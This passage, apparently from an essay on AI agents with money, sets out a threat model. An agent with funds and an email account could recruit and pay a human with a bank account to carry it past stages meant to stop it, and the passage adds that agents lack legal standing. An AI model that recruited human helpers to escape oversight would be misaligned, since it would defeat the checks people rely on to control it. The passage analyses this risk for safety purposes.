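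The stages are also less independent than they look in the table. One person with a bank account and a valid signature could help with nearly all of them, and an agent with money and an email account could look for such a person and offer to pay. An older trading program could not have recruited anyone. The protection therefore depends partly on everyone refusing such offers, including the least careful people.

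That person would gain a great deal of control over the agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that an agent can move money, but American law does not hold it responsible for what it does. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, sees this as the main problem with agents' wallets, because an injured customer or business has to find a person to blame. The agent would also find it hard to enforce a deal with a helper, because it has no legal standing. If it put $1 million in the helper's bank account, the helper could keep the money and the agent could not sue. A helper who sincerely wanted the agent to be independent would be more dangerous than one interested only in the money.
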